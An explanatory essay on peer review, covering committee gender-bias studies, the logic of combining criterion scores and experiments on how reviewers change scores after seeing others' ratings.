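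Accountability looks more promising. WAPPP Wire (2016), a blog of Harvard's Women and Public Policy Program, describes later work by Castilla in which managers had to answer for their pay decisions and make the process and its results visible. Once they did, sex, race and other demographic differences no longer had a significant effect on bonuses, and performance ratings counted for more.

### Forty French promotion committees

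Almost all of this evidence comes from people judging invented applicants rather than from real scientific committees, whose decisions affect careers. These experiments have produced conflicting results about whether evaluators favour men or women. Ceci and Williams (2026), in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, complain that leading science media still widely cite the claim of bias against women in faculty hiring.

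Régner, Thinus-Blanc and colleagues (2019), in *Committees with implicit biases promote fewer women*, obtained two years of decisions from 40 committees with 414 members in total. The committees award senior posts at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in fields from particle physics to political science. All the candidates had already met the CNRS's standard of excellence, so the committees had to judge less measurable qualities such as originality. They discussed each candidate and then the final list, and aimed for consensus, a setting in which criteria can shift easily.

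Just before the first year's meetings, the committees learned that researchers would study whether their decisions were biased against women. Soon after starting work that year, members took an implicit association test, which times people as they sort words. Someone who sorts faster when "male" and "science" share a key than when "female" and "science" do is said to associate science with men. Members also filled in a questionnaire about why there are fewer women in science. Régner and colleagues combined four of the answers into a score for how much a committee attributed the shortage to external barriers (discrimination and family constraints) rather than to a lack of ability. The same committees met again a year later, and nobody reminded them of the study.

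The researchers divided the success rate of female candidates by that of male candidates, so a ratio of 1 means equal success and a ratio below 1 favours men. They found no significant bias overall in either year. Converted back from the logarithms they used, the margin of error for the first year runs from about 0.85 to 1.23. The study could therefore have missed a bias in a typical committee of about 15 per cent against women or 23 per cent in their favour.

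A committee's implicit associations alone did not predict its decisions either. The correlation was 0.16 in the first year and −0.06 in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. The effect in the paper's title appeared only when Régner and colleagues combined implicit associations with beliefs about external barriers to women. Committees that strongly associated science with men and did not believe in such barriers promoted fewer women in the second year relative to the first. Among committees that did believe in them, implicit associations made no difference. In CNRS's *Even scientists have gender stereotypes*, not believing means blaming women's choices or abilities more often than discrimination or family life, so a committee could fall into this group without denying that discrimination exists.

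The researchers had predicted this pattern because they expected committees to be on their best behaviour while they knew someone was watching, and to relax a year later. Comparing each committee with itself also controls for stable differences between disciplines, such as the small number of women in physics.

But the design does not show that beliefs caused the change. Nobody assigned beliefs to committees, and members who doubt that barriers exist may differ from others in many ways. The candidates also changed between the two years. Every committee heard about the study in the first year, so there was no comparison group. If the researchers had told a random half of the committees about the study, they could have separated the effect of being watched from the effects of other changes.

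The numbers are also small enough for chance to matter a great deal. In the first year, the mathematics committee promoted 1 of 9 women and 9 of 46 men, a ratio of 0.57. In the second year, it promoted 2 of 7 women and 5 of 42 men, a ratio of 2.40. If one of those two women had lost her place to a man, the ratio would have been 1. Across all committees, the ratios in the two years correlated at only 0.35.

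Frederick Oswald and colleagues pooled studies of racial and ethnic discrimination in 2013 and found that the implicit association test predicted behaviour poorly. People's scores from two sittings correlate at only about 0.5. Averaging the scores of a committee's members would help if committees differed much from each other, but these hardly did. Scores in a large French sample had a standard deviation of 0.43. If committees of about ten people were drawn from it at random, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the real committees' averages had one of 0.15. So whether a committee was "strongly biased" depended largely on who happened to sit on it, and perhaps half of the difference between committees was measurement error. Such error is usually more likely to hide a real relationship than to create a false one, but a pattern that depends on two measures and 40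 committees still needs repeating before a funder relies on it.

Régner and colleagues conclude that committees should learn about gender bias, but did not test any training. The CNRS has offered its committees training on stereotypes since 2019, and each committee now has a member responsible for gender equality. According to the European Physical Society's notice *Even scientists have gender stereotype*, the researchers warned that the training would not be fully effective unless members also learned exactly when stereotypes influence decisions and how to control them. Whether grant reviewers score women and men differently is a separate question that only funders' own records can answer.

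### Fixing the meaning of "innovation"

Most funders already publish their criteria before reviewers open a proposal, but this binds reviewers only loosely. A list of criteria leaves open how much each one counts, and sometimes what it means. A reviewer could take "innovation" to mean a new technique, a new question, or an old method carried into another field, and may decide that the best meaning is the one that suits the proposal they like.

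Reviewers can shift criteria more easily when the terms are vague. Uhlmann and Nosek (2012) point out that people tend to see themselves as far above average in athletic ability when nobody has defined it, but can no longer choose a flattering definition when someone else defines it first. A funder could likewise define "innovation" by stating which kinds of novelty it wants, giving an example of a high and a low score for each, and setting their relative weights, though any rule for combining criteria has formal limits. It would have to set this definition before reviewers saw the proposals, and preferably before they knew who had applied.

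Fixed definitions and weights should reduce noise as well as bias. Two reviewers might agree that a proposal deserves 8 out of 10 for its technique and 4 for its question. If one gives technique 60 per cent of the weight and the other gives it 40, their overall scores will be 6.4 and 5.6. Shared weights would remove this difference, which can arise even when neither reviewer is prejudiced. No experiment described here has tested this on a working panel, but a funder could easily do so by giving half of its panels fixed definitions and weights and comparing their scores with those of the rest.

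Committing to criteria will not help if the criteria are unfair. If a funder decides beforehand that innovation means using expensive equipment, panels will consistently favour rich laboratories. Reviewers can still misjudge how well a proposal meets a criterion, or ask more of some applicants than of others.

Strict weights may do the most harm to innovative proposals, because a new idea may have a strength that nobody thought to list, and it would get no credit for it. A funder could let reviewers reward such a strength if they describe it in writing and say how much it added to the score. The funder could then check whether reviewers make these exceptions as often for unknown applicants as for famous ones.

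## Combining several criteria into one score

Reviewers who agree on what "innovation" means, and on how innovative a proposal is, still have to decide how much weight to give innovation relative to a sound method. Combining scores on several criteria into one overall score is called commensuration. In *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, Lee (2015) introduced the term "commensuration bias" for the distortions that can arise at this step.

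Two reviewers who agree on every part of a proposal can still weight the parts differently and disagree about the whole. These differences are mostly noise, but they become bias when most reviewers lean the same way. Lee cites an analysis of 32,546 NIH proposals from 2010, in which a one-point change in the score for approach, meaning method, was associated with a 6.7-point change in the overall score, compared with 1.4 points for innovation. These are presumably points on NIH's final scale, which runs from 10 to 90. Lee thinks innovation counted for too little at an agency that says it wants creative discoveries, though NIH had never told reviewers how much weight to give it.

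Swiss reviewers also gave methods about twice as much weight as the applicant's track record. Würth, Milzow and Egger, in *Influence of Evaluation Criteria on Overall Assessment in Peer Review*, analysed 21,902 reviews for the Swiss National Science Foundation, with scores from 1 to 6. An extra point for methods was associated with an overall score 0.44 points higher, compared with 0.40 for scientific relevance and 0.22 for track record.

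Averages like these do not show how much individual reviewers share the same priorities. Hug (2023) noted in *How do referees integrate evaluation criteria into their overall judgment?* that little was known about whether reviewers use the same criteria or how they combine them.

In *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, the philosopher Remco Heesen (2022) asks whether even a reviewer working alone could combine criteria without bias. Heesen distinguishes two kinds of bias. Proposal-independent bias favours one criterion whatever the proposal, though Heesen counts only the extreme case, in which a higher score on that criterion always brings a higher overall score. Proposal-dependent bias gives two proposals different overall scores although their criterion scores are identical. This might happen because a prejudiced reviewer reweights the criteria to suit a favoured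 applicant, though Heesen notes that a search for such bias against Black applicants at NIH mostly found none. It would also happen if a reviewer let a proposal's overall score depend on the other proposals under review.

### What the numbers mean

Heesen's argument works with ordinal scores, which only rank proposals on a criterion, and with cardinal scores, where the size of the gaps between scores is also meaningful, as with degrees Celsius. He rules out a scale with a true zero, because reviewers can't sensibly say that a proposal has zero innovation or is twice as innovative as another.

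Heesen also assumes that scores on different criteria are not comparable. He doubts that reviewers would learn anything from comparing a 7 for significance with a 7 for approach.

Without comparability, a reviewer cannot simply add the scores up. Take three proposals, with higher scores better:

| | Importance | Rigour | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 2 |

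Each proposal has a total of 6. But if the criteria have no common unit, the funder could just as well score importance as 10, 20 and 30 instead of 1, 2 and 3. The proposals keep the same order on importance, with equal gaps between them, but the totals become 15 for P, 24 for Q and 33 for R. Multiplying the rigour scores by ten instead would put Q first, and multiplying the novelty scores by ten would put P first.

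Counting wins avoids this problem because it uses only the order on each criterion, but it can produce a cycle. Q beats P on importance and rigour, R beats Q on importance and novelty, and P beats R on rigour and novelty. The overall scores would have to put Q above P, R above Q and P above R, which no three numbers can do. Voting theorists call the same cycle among three voters the Condorcet paradox.

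### Four conditions and a theorem

Perhaps some cleverer rule would work. Heesen sets four conditions that a rule must meet to be free of commensuration bias:

- Universal domain: the rule gives overall scores for every possible combination of criterion scores. A funder might declare some combinations impossible, such as high innovation from an unsuitable applicant, but scoring is partly subjective and they may turn up anyway.
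- Weak Pareto: a proposal that scores higher than another on every criterion also scores higher overall.
- Non-dominance: no single criterion settles every comparison on which it favours one proposal. If one did, the others would matter only as tie-breakers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how two proposals rank against each other depends only on their own criterion scores, not on those of a third.

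In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet four conditions of this sort when there are at least three candidates. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended the result to cardinal scores that can't be compared between voters. Heesen treats criteria as voters and proposals as candidates. He concludes that a reviewer who has three or more proposals and must score whatever comes in cannot avoid commensuration bias.

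NIH reviewers easily meet that threshold. Each scores about five proposals, because the panel has 33 people and each of its 53 proposals gets three reviewers. NIH has cut its scored criteria to two, but this does not help, as a simple case shows.

Suppose that a proposal's overall score depends only on its own scores for importance and rigour, and that one proposal leads on importance while another leads on rigour. The two leads have no common unit, so their sizes cannot be compared, and the scoring rule has to treat every such conflict alike. Either the same criterion decides every conflict, or every conflict is a tie. With ties, a proposal can end up with the same overall score as one it beats on both criteria. For example, if A scores 5 on both criteria, B scores 4 on both, and C scores 6 for importance and 3 for rigour, then C ties with both A and B, so A and B must also tie.

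Independence is the most restrictive of the four conditions. Suppose a reviewer gives each proposal in the table 2 points for coming first on a criterion, 1 for second and 0 for third. P, Q and R tie on 3 points each. If R's novelty score then rises from 2 to 4, Q leads P by 3 points to 2, although neither P nor Q has changed.

A reviewer might have good reason to compare proposals. If there are already several strong ones on antibiotics, one on the genetics of heart disease may deserve a higher overall score. Heesen sympathises, but points out that NIH told its reviewers not to compare applications. He adds that a reviewer could record the reason under a separate criterion, perhaps "uniqueness". Once every good reason has a criterion, proposals with identical criterion scores should receive identical overall scores, almost by definition.

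This answer protects the theorem, but it only moves the dependence on other proposals into a criterion score. It also makes the bias harder to find in real records, because two proposals with the same official scores may deserve different overall scores if reviewers are weighing strengths that the form doesn't list.

### Bias without prejudice

The theorem concerns the logic of combining scores, so hiding applicants' names would not remove the difficulty. A reviewer who marked women down on every criterion, but combined the marks in the same way for everyone, would be showing prejudice but not commensuration bias. The theorem therefore provides no evidence about whether reviewers are prejudiced against any group.

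Heesen also uses "bias" to cover more than error in a consistent direction. A dominant criterion produces bias in this narrower sense, because it favours proposals that are strong on that criterion. Breaking independence may raise or lower proposals with no consistent pattern, which is closer to noise. Refusing to score some combinations is hard to call either bias or noise. In an early draft, Heesen (2019) conceded that this refusal is perhaps not a bias "in the same sense" as the other failures, but in the published version he treats all four as commensuration bias.

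The theorem also does not show how often a rule will fail in practice. A rule that must fail on some possible set of scores may work well on the scores a reviewer actually has. If three proposals were ranked at random on each of three criteria, counting wins would produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 6 per cent. That figure would be higher with more proposals and lower if the criteria tended to agree.

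### Can reviewers compare scores across criteria?

As Heesen acknowledges, the impossibility no longer holds if scores on different criteria share a scale. Funders often treat them as if they do. NIH scores both importance and rigour from 1 to 9. Its rule that the overall score should be no better than the score for importance makes sense only if a 4 for importance means roughly the same as a 4 overall.

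Reviewers who share a set of labels may still apply different standards. Pier et al. (2017) note that NIH attaches one adjective to each number but leaves reviewers to decide how an "exceptional" proposal differs from an "outstanding" one. If reviewers cannot say how the two ratings differ on a single criterion, they will struggle to compare ratings across criteria.

In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) gives the formal version of this reply, although he writes about choosing between scientific theories and does not cite Heesen. He asks scientists to grade each theory on every criterion with the same words, from "excellent" to "poor". Infinitely many rules for combining the grades then satisfy his versions of Arrow's conditions. One is to assign points to the grades, say 10 for "excellent" and 7 for "very good", but he objects that nothing justifies those numbers.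 He prefers a rule based on the median grade, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed for ranking wines and political candidates.

If the scores of P, Q and R are shared grades, each proposal has one 3, one 2 and one 1. Under the median rule the three proposals tie, which removes the cycle. A median also limits the effect of one mistaken grade, but this has a drawback for a funder. A proposal with two grades of "very good" and one of "poor" would beat one with three of "good", even if the "poor" was for a method that could not work.

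Heesen finds it more plausible that scores are comparable across reviewers, since funders can tell all reviewers what each score should mean. Averaging their overall scores, as NIH does, would then meet his conditions, but this assumes each reviewer has already combined the criteria. A further theorem, due to Kevin Roberts and Christian List, shows that any method that starts from all the criterion scores and meets the other conditions must let one criterion dominate, however many reviewers there are, unless scores are also comparable across criteria.

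### Fixing the weights

A funder could announce that importance counts for 50 per cent, rigour for 30 and novelty for 20. R then scores 2.2, Q 2.1 and P 1.7, which gives a clear ranking in which every criterion affects the result. On Heesen's premises, this formula adds quantities that have no common unit. That objection is fair if the weights are supposed to show how good the proposals already were, but weaker if the funder is deciding what it wants to fund, much as an examiner decides how many marks a question is worth.

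When a funder publishes weights with its criteria, they become part of its definition of merit, and a panel that follows them can be neutral in applying that definition. But choosing the weights is a policy decision, and applying them uniformly does not make them neutral between kinds of research. Weights of 20 per cent for importance, 50 for rigour and 30 for novelty would put Q first and R last. Würth and colleagues found that reviewers gave methods more weight in biology and medicine, and track record more weight in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering. They suggest that these differences may reflect research cultures, which a single set of weights would override.

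Fixed weights also let any strength make up for any weakness. On NIH's scale, where 1 is best, a proposal scoring 8 for importance and 2 for rigour would get an overall score of 5 under equal weights. NIH's guidance allows that proposal an overall score no better than 8.

More elaborate rules can express such limits, but they are hard to write. The organisers of AAAI 2013, an artificial intelligence conference, wanted "exciting but imperfect" papers. They told reviewers to recommend "strong accept" for any paper with a 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one of eight criteria and no 1 on any of them. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia point out in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) that a clearly written but boring paper would have qualified. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

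Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning the rule from the reviewers instead. Their method finds the single rule that comes closest to the overall scores reviewers gave, among rules in which a higher criterion score never lowers the overall score. They then use this rule to recalculate the overall score in every review. When they tried it on 9,197 reviews from another conference, the papers it selected overlapped 79.2 per cent with those the conference had accepted, but nobody knows which selection was better.

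In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues question whether anyone should use the method. The proofs in its favour assume that all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores, but real reviewers do not. Without that assumption, a reviewer can sometimes change the result a lot by misreporting an opinion very slightly.

In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) used the same approach to estimate roughly how much differences in weighting matter. They fitted a shared rule to 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and estimate that nearly 16 per cent of decisions would change if every reviewer had followed it. The reviews were of finished papers, not proposals, and the estimate relies on a simplified model that accepts the papers with the highest average scores. Many papers were also so close to the cut-off that small changes mattered.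 In the same model, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's score by a single level would reverse the decision on about 30 per cent of them.

A learned rule makes reviewers more consistent, but it also copies any bias that most of them share. If NIH had fitted such a rule to its 2010 scores, it would have fixed the weight of innovation at only about a fifth of the weight of approach.

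## Reviewers shown invented scores from other reviewers

A formula for combining criteria treats each reviewer's scores as fixed, but panel members learn what their colleagues think before they vote and can change their scores as a result. Psychologists have studied such changes in the laboratory since the 1930s. More recently, researchers have tested working scientists by showing them invented scores presented as other reviewers'.

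### A still light and three lines

In a completely dark room, a small stationary point of light appears to move because the eyes make tiny involuntary movements. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif used this illusion in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935) to see how people judge something when they have nothing to measure it against. According to *Autokinetic Effect*, an encyclopedia article, people who judged alone how far the light moved each settled on their own range, somewhere between one and ten inches. When people judged together, their estimates converged. Sherif (1937) added that each group arrived at its own standard, which could differ from another group's, and that members kept to it when they later judged alone.

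A proposal's merit is less ambiguous than the apparent movement of a stationary light, but individual reviewers agree so little that something similar could happen on a panel.

Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines was as long as a fourth, a task with an obvious answer. Everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. According to the British Psychological Society's *The line between conformity and resistance*, people who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but 76 per cent of participants gave the majority's wrong answer at least once. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) put the share of wrong answers under pressure at 36.8 per cent, so participants still resisted the majority nearly two times in three. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, errors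 fell to about a quarter of that level.

Some participants told Asch that they had given answers they knew to be wrong so as not to spoil his results. Others doubted their own eyes. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named the two pressures that Sunstein describes: informational influence, when people take others' opinions as evidence, and normative influence, when they go along to fit in. Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's task with participants who sat in separate booths and answered anonymously by pressing buttons. These participants made fewer errors, but still many more than people judging alone. A panel that votes in private can expect less normative influence, but its members will still treat each other's scores as evidence.

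Discussion can shift a group's average opinion as well as narrow the spread. Group polarisation is the tendency of a group to end a discussion further in the direction its members already leaned. For example, three reviewers who give a proposal 2, 3 and 4 on NIH's scale, where 1 is best, have converged if they then all settle on 3, and polarised if they all settle on 2.

The first evidence of group polarisation came from James Stoner, who found in 1961 that groups recommended riskier choices than their members had recommended alone. In later experiments, groups became more cautious on some dilemmas. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect was not confined to risk. After group discussion, French students liked President de Gaulle more and Americans less, in each case strengthening the attitude they already held. On a grant panel, polarisation would do little harm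 if it only pushed strong and weak proposals further apart, but it would do more if members shared a slight prejudice against a kind of proposal, because discussion would strengthen that prejudice.

### The medical-school experiment

Findings about students may not apply to scientists, who know their subject and whose reputations depend on being right. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment inside a real competition, held with Harvard Medical School in 2017. Applicants had up to three pages to describe a health problem that computing might help solve. Of the 47 proposals submitted, twelve won prizes of 500 or 1,000 dollars. The reviewers were 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools, about three quarters at Harvard.

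Each reviewer worked online and gave five criterion scores and an overall score from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). Reviewers did not know who the applicants or the other reviewers were. The next screen showed their own scores beside a range, such as 2 to 5, which was presented as other reviewers' scores but which the researchers had invented. The whole range lay either above or below the reviewer's overall score, so all the other reviewers seemed to disagree with it. The reviewer could then change the score. In 30 control reviews, reviewers saw only their own scores again and had the same chance to change them. The organisers based the awards on the initial scores alone, so the invented scores did not affect who won.

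Reviewers changed their overall score in 47.1 per cent of the reviews in which they saw invented scores, and in none of the 30 control reviews. With so few control reviews, the true rate without invented scores could be as high as about 10 per cent, which is still far below 47.1 per cent. All but one of the changes were towards the invented scores, and 87 per cent of the changes were by a single point.

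These reviewers had little reason to fear disapproval, since only the staff running the competition could see what they did. Most of the influence must therefore have been informational, unless the habit of fitting in is so ingrained that it persists in private. The researchers had also expected reviewers to listen more to people in their own discipline, so they attributed the invented scores either to data scientists or to life scientists in a similar field. This made almost no difference, as reviewers changed 48 per cent of their scores when the others supposedly shared their discipline and 46 per cent when they did not.

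### Women changed their scores more often, and famous scientists less

Women were 13.9 percentage points more likely than men to change a score, or 12.5 points after Teplitskiy and colleagues adjusted for rank, confidence, expertise and other differences. With an overall rate of 47 per cent, the unadjusted gap implies rates of roughly 57 per cent for women and 43 per cent for men. Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* described women as "13.9 per cent more likely" to do so, which understates a relative difference of about a third.

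The women's initial scores do not seem to have needed more correction than the men's. They were as close to the average of the other reviewers' scores, and the women had reported nearly the same confidence as the men. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that women in male-dominated fields assume the unseen reviewers are more competent than they are themselves. In support, they found that the gap shrank as the share of women in a field rose, and disappeared where women were a little over half. But they estimated that share from the nine or so people who reviewed the same proposal, which is a rough guide to a whole field.

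The researchers measured status by h-index, which is 40 for a scientist who has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each. The top tenth of reviewers had an h-index above 68. According to the paper's summary, these reviewers changed their scores 24 per cent less often than others. In the regressions, which compare them with the less cited half of the sample, the gap is 26 or 27 percentage points. Both estimates depend on the roughly 29 reviewers in the top tenth.

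Because the experiment randomly selected which reviewers saw invented scores, it shows that the scores influenced reviewers. Gender and fame were not randomly assigned, so the differences between groups of reviewers are correlations that something unmeasured could explain.

If the gaps are real, they give some panel members more say than others. Suppose that a woman and a highly cited colleague disagree by several points and see each other's scores. She has a 57 per cent chance of moving a point towards him, and he has a 27 per cent chance of moving a point towards her. The expected change in the average of their two scores is 0.15 points in his direction, which is small but could matter to a proposal near the funding line. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that if famous reviewers favour applicants they are connected to, those applicants will gain, but they could not test this because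 the applicants were anonymous.

### Low scores are harder to move

In the paper, reviewers lowered 64 per cent of very high scores (7 or 8) but raised only 24 per cent of very low ones (1 or 2). These percentages cover only the extremes of the scale, which accounted for 127 of the 423 reviews.

The comparison between high and low scores is also not randomized, because reviewers who gave an 8 could only see lower scores and reviewers who gave a 1 could only see higher ones. Someone who gives a 1 may have found a fatal flaw, which is a reason to keep the score however high the others are. For initial scores from 3 to 6, where chance decided whether the invented range was higher or lower, reviewers changed about half of their scores in either case. Very low scores were the unusual ones, since after adjustment for other differences, reviewers were 28 percentage points less likely to change them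 than very high scores and 36 points less likely to change them than middling ones.

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, repeated the experiment with more money at stake. Applicants submitted 50 proposals for research on the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body, and five proposals won up to $50,000 each. The 92 reviewers scored proposals from 1 to 9, with higher scores again meaning better, and then saw an invented range of other reviewers' scores, either 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9. The range no longer depended on the reviewer's own score, so some reviewers saw a range that included the score they had given.

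Lane and colleagues pooled the two competitions. Compared with reviewers who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. The researchers call this a negativity bias. Among middling scores, where reviewers could be shown either higher or lower ones, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up, a gap smaller than its margin of error. The gap widened to 0.91 against 0.51 when Lane and colleagues compared different reviews by the same person, but this left only 305 reviews and a wide margin of error. Negativity bias is plausible, but the fairest comparisons don't establish it.

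In the microbiome competition, reviewers had to explain why they had or had not changed a score. When the invented scores were lower than the reviewer's own, 85 per cent of the explanations discussed the proposal itself, compared with 74 per cent when they were higher and 62 per cent when they matched. One reviewer who had given a 5 saw a range of 1 to 3, lowered the score to 3, and then wrote that the applicants had not explained how they would control for a major influence on gut bacteria. Another who had given a 2 saw a range of 4 to 6 but kept the 2, and wrote, "My score is not influenced by other reviewers' evaluation."

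The first reviewer's objection may have been sound. If so, the invented scores prompted a more careful reading, which is what a funder hopes discussion will do. But low scores prompted this more readily than high ones. If low scores send reviewers back to look for faults and high scores do not send them back to look for strengths, a panel will learn more from discussion about a proposal's faults than about its strengths.

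### What this would do to novel proposals

Both research teams argue that this asymmetry would hurt risky proposals, which tend to divide reviewers. Suppose that three reviewers each give a safe proposal a 5 on the eight-point scale, while a novel one gets an 8, a 5 and a 2. Both average 5. When the reviewers see each other's scores, they have no reason to change those for the safe proposal. For the novel one, suppose that the 8 has a 64 per cent chance of falling by a point, the 2 has a 24 per cent chance of rising by a point, and the 5 stays the same. The novel proposal's expected average is now 4.87, while the safe one's is still 5.

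An applicant who understood this would try to avoid low scores rather than attract high ones, and would write a safer proposal. The panel would become more conservative even if every member wanted to support bold research, whereas Stoner's groups became more willing to take risks.

Nobody has yet observed this whole sequence. Neither experiment measured how novel or risky the proposals were, so the claim that novel ones get more divided scores is an assumption. If reviewers instead agree that a novel proposal is mediocre, there will be no high scores to lose, because the prejudice will have lowered the scores before reviewers see each other's.

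Lane and colleagues checked how much the changes could affect awards. They selected the 160 reviews in which the invented range included the real average of the other reviewers' scores, which made these cases more realistic. Reviewers lowered 40 of these scores and raised 14. Had the organisers used the new scores, four of the top ten proposals in the computing competition and two of the top five in the microbiome competition would have lost their places. That is a lot of turnover, but the 160 reviews covered 72 proposals, about two reviews each, and with so few scores behind each average, a one-point change can easily reorder the list.

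### When it makes sense to change a score

Misha Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education that it is "generally good to take other opinions into account", but that he was concerned that some groups did so more than others.

A short calculation shows why he is right. Suppose that two reviewers are equally good judges. Each one's score is the proposal's true merit plus an error, which is zero on average and has variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. If one reviewer averages the two scores, the variance of the error becomes

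(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

If the errors are independent, as the Spearman-Brown formula assumes, ρ is 0 and the typical error shrinks by 29 per cent. A reviewer who wants to be accurate should therefore always move halfway towards the score of an equally good independent colleague, whether it is higher or lower. If several such colleagues agree with each other, the reviewer should move further.

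The medical-school reviewers moved much less than this. The middle of the invented range was on average 2.75 points from their own score, so the score of even one trustworthy colleague would have justified a move of about 1.4 points. The average change, including reviewers who did not move, was about half a point. By this standard, women came closer than men to the best policy, and the most cited scientists were furthest from it. These scientists' initial scores were no closer than anyone else's to the average of the other reviewers, so greater skill at reviewing does not seem to justify their stubbornness. The stubborn reviewers lost nothing in this case because the invented scores contained no information, but they had no way of knowing that.

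Averaging helps less when the reviewers' errors are correlated. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, averaging reduces the typical error by only 13 per cent, and if ρ is 1, it does not reduce it. Two reviewers who trained in the same laboratory and distrust the same method may be encouraged to find that they agree, although the second opinion adds almost no information.

Opinions also stop being independent once people have heard each other. Suppose reviewer A gives a proposal a 3 and reviewer B gives it a 7. B hears A's score first, sensibly averages the two and announces a 5. A takes this for B's own opinion, averages it with the original 3 and arrives at 4. Their mean is now 4.5 instead of 5. A's original score counts for five eighths of the result and B's for three eighths, only because A spoke first.

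A funder that averages its reviewers' scores gains less from such changes than the reviewers do. If three reviewers give 3, 5 and 7, and all of them move to 5, the average is still 5, but the funder can no longer see that they disagreed. Discussion improves the average only if the people who know more persuade those who know less. If women change their scores more than men do and famous reviewers hardly change theirs, but all are equally accurate, discussion gives some reviewers' opinions more weight for no good reason.

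### Does the first speaker steer the discussion?

Reviewers in the two competitions saw only numbers, and they could not ask for the reasons behind them because the other reviewers did not exist. At machine-learning conferences, reviewers score finished papers separately and then discuss each one in writing. Two research teams have run randomised trials on these discussions.

*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the person who speaks first has too much influence. There was good reason to suspect this, because the first number people hear often acts as an anchor that pulls later estimates towards it. Observers of real panels have looked for the same effect. In some earlier experiments, the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than the members' initial opinions did.

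The trial took place at ICML 2020, a leading conference, and involved 2,797 reviewers and 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. For a random half of the papers, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to join in. For the other half they reversed the order. Not everyone complied, but the most favourable reviewer opened 53 per cent of discussions in the first group and 9 per cent in the second. The reviewers who opened the discussion had given average initial scores of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6.

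The conference accepted 21 per cent of the papers whose discussion was meant to open favourably and 25 per cent of the others. Herding would have produced the opposite pattern, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Allowing for the margin of error, asking for a favourable opening raised the acceptance rate by at most 1 percentage point. The requests changed who spoke first for fewer than half of the papers, so the effect of actually speaking first could be a little over twice as large, which would still be small.

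In the ICML discussions, however, the reviewers did influence each other. Scores for the same paper moved closer together, by about the same amount in both groups. Reviewers who opened the discussion with a favourable view lowered their scores, those who opened with an unfavourable view raised theirs, and the other reviewers moved towards them, so the average score hardly changed. This does not show whether a different panel would reach similar scores.

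### Does it help to hide the reviewers' names?

Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other in peer review discussions*, studied a smaller conference, UAI 2022. They randomly divided papers and reviewers into two groups. Reviewers of 310 papers could see each other's names during the discussion, and reviewers of 322 papers could not. In both groups, the meta-reviewer, a more senior researcher who made the final decision, knew who everyone was.

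To measure the influence of seniority, Rastogi and colleagues took the papers that had both senior and junior reviewers, 242 where reviewers saw names and 242 where names were hidden, and checked whose initial score was closest to the final decision. When reviewers saw names, a senior reviewer's score was closest for 50 per cent of papers and a junior reviewer's for 25 per cent, with ties for the rest. When names were hidden, the figures were 40 and 29 per cent. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two groups of papers about one time in 25 (p = 0.04).

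This is suggestive at best. Rastogi and colleagues tested several outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would reach statistical significance by chance. Senior reviewers also wrote 63 per cent of the reviews in the group with names and 60 per cent in the group without, so decisions in the group with names would have fallen closest to a senior's score slightly more often even if nobody had deferred.

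Most of the other comparisons showed no clear difference. Reviewers wrote an average of 0.53 comments per paper when names were hidden and 0.46 when they were not, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Surprisingly, senior reviewers wrote more when anonymous, while juniors wrote about as much either way. The conference accepted 36 per cent of papers in one group and 37 per cent in the other. A language model rated the comments as equally polite, and the reviewers who answered a survey felt about equally free to disagree. Of the 167 people who answered a question about dishonesty, 12 said they had seen some, at this conference or elsewhere, that arose because reviewers knew each other's names.

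### Why the results differ

The medical-school experiments tested whether reviewers change their scores after seeing others' scores, while the ICML trial tested whether the order of speaking changes the decision, so their results can both hold. Reviewers changed their scores in both settings. The order of speaking need not change the decision, because if every reviewer moves towards the middle, the middle stays where it was. The invented scores could raise or lower the average because no real reviewer had given them, so nobody could move in return.

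The reviewers also faced different kinds of pressure. At the medical schools, all the other reviewers seemed to disagree with them. Stelmakh and colleagues chose papers on which the real reviewers were divided, so a reviewer under pressure would often have had an ally, and in Asch's experiment an ally removed most of the conformity. ICML reviewers could also read every review before they commented, so they learned little from the first speaker. They could weigh each other's reasons, whereas the medical faculty had to guess why another reviewer would give a 2.

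Evidence from both settings weakly suggests that status affects how much reviewers influence one another. Highly cited scientists at the medical schools changed their scores less, and senior reviewers at UAI may have had more influence when their names were visible. However, researchers did not randomly assign status in either study, and the UAI trial did not record whether junior reviewers changed their scores to match those of senior reviewers.

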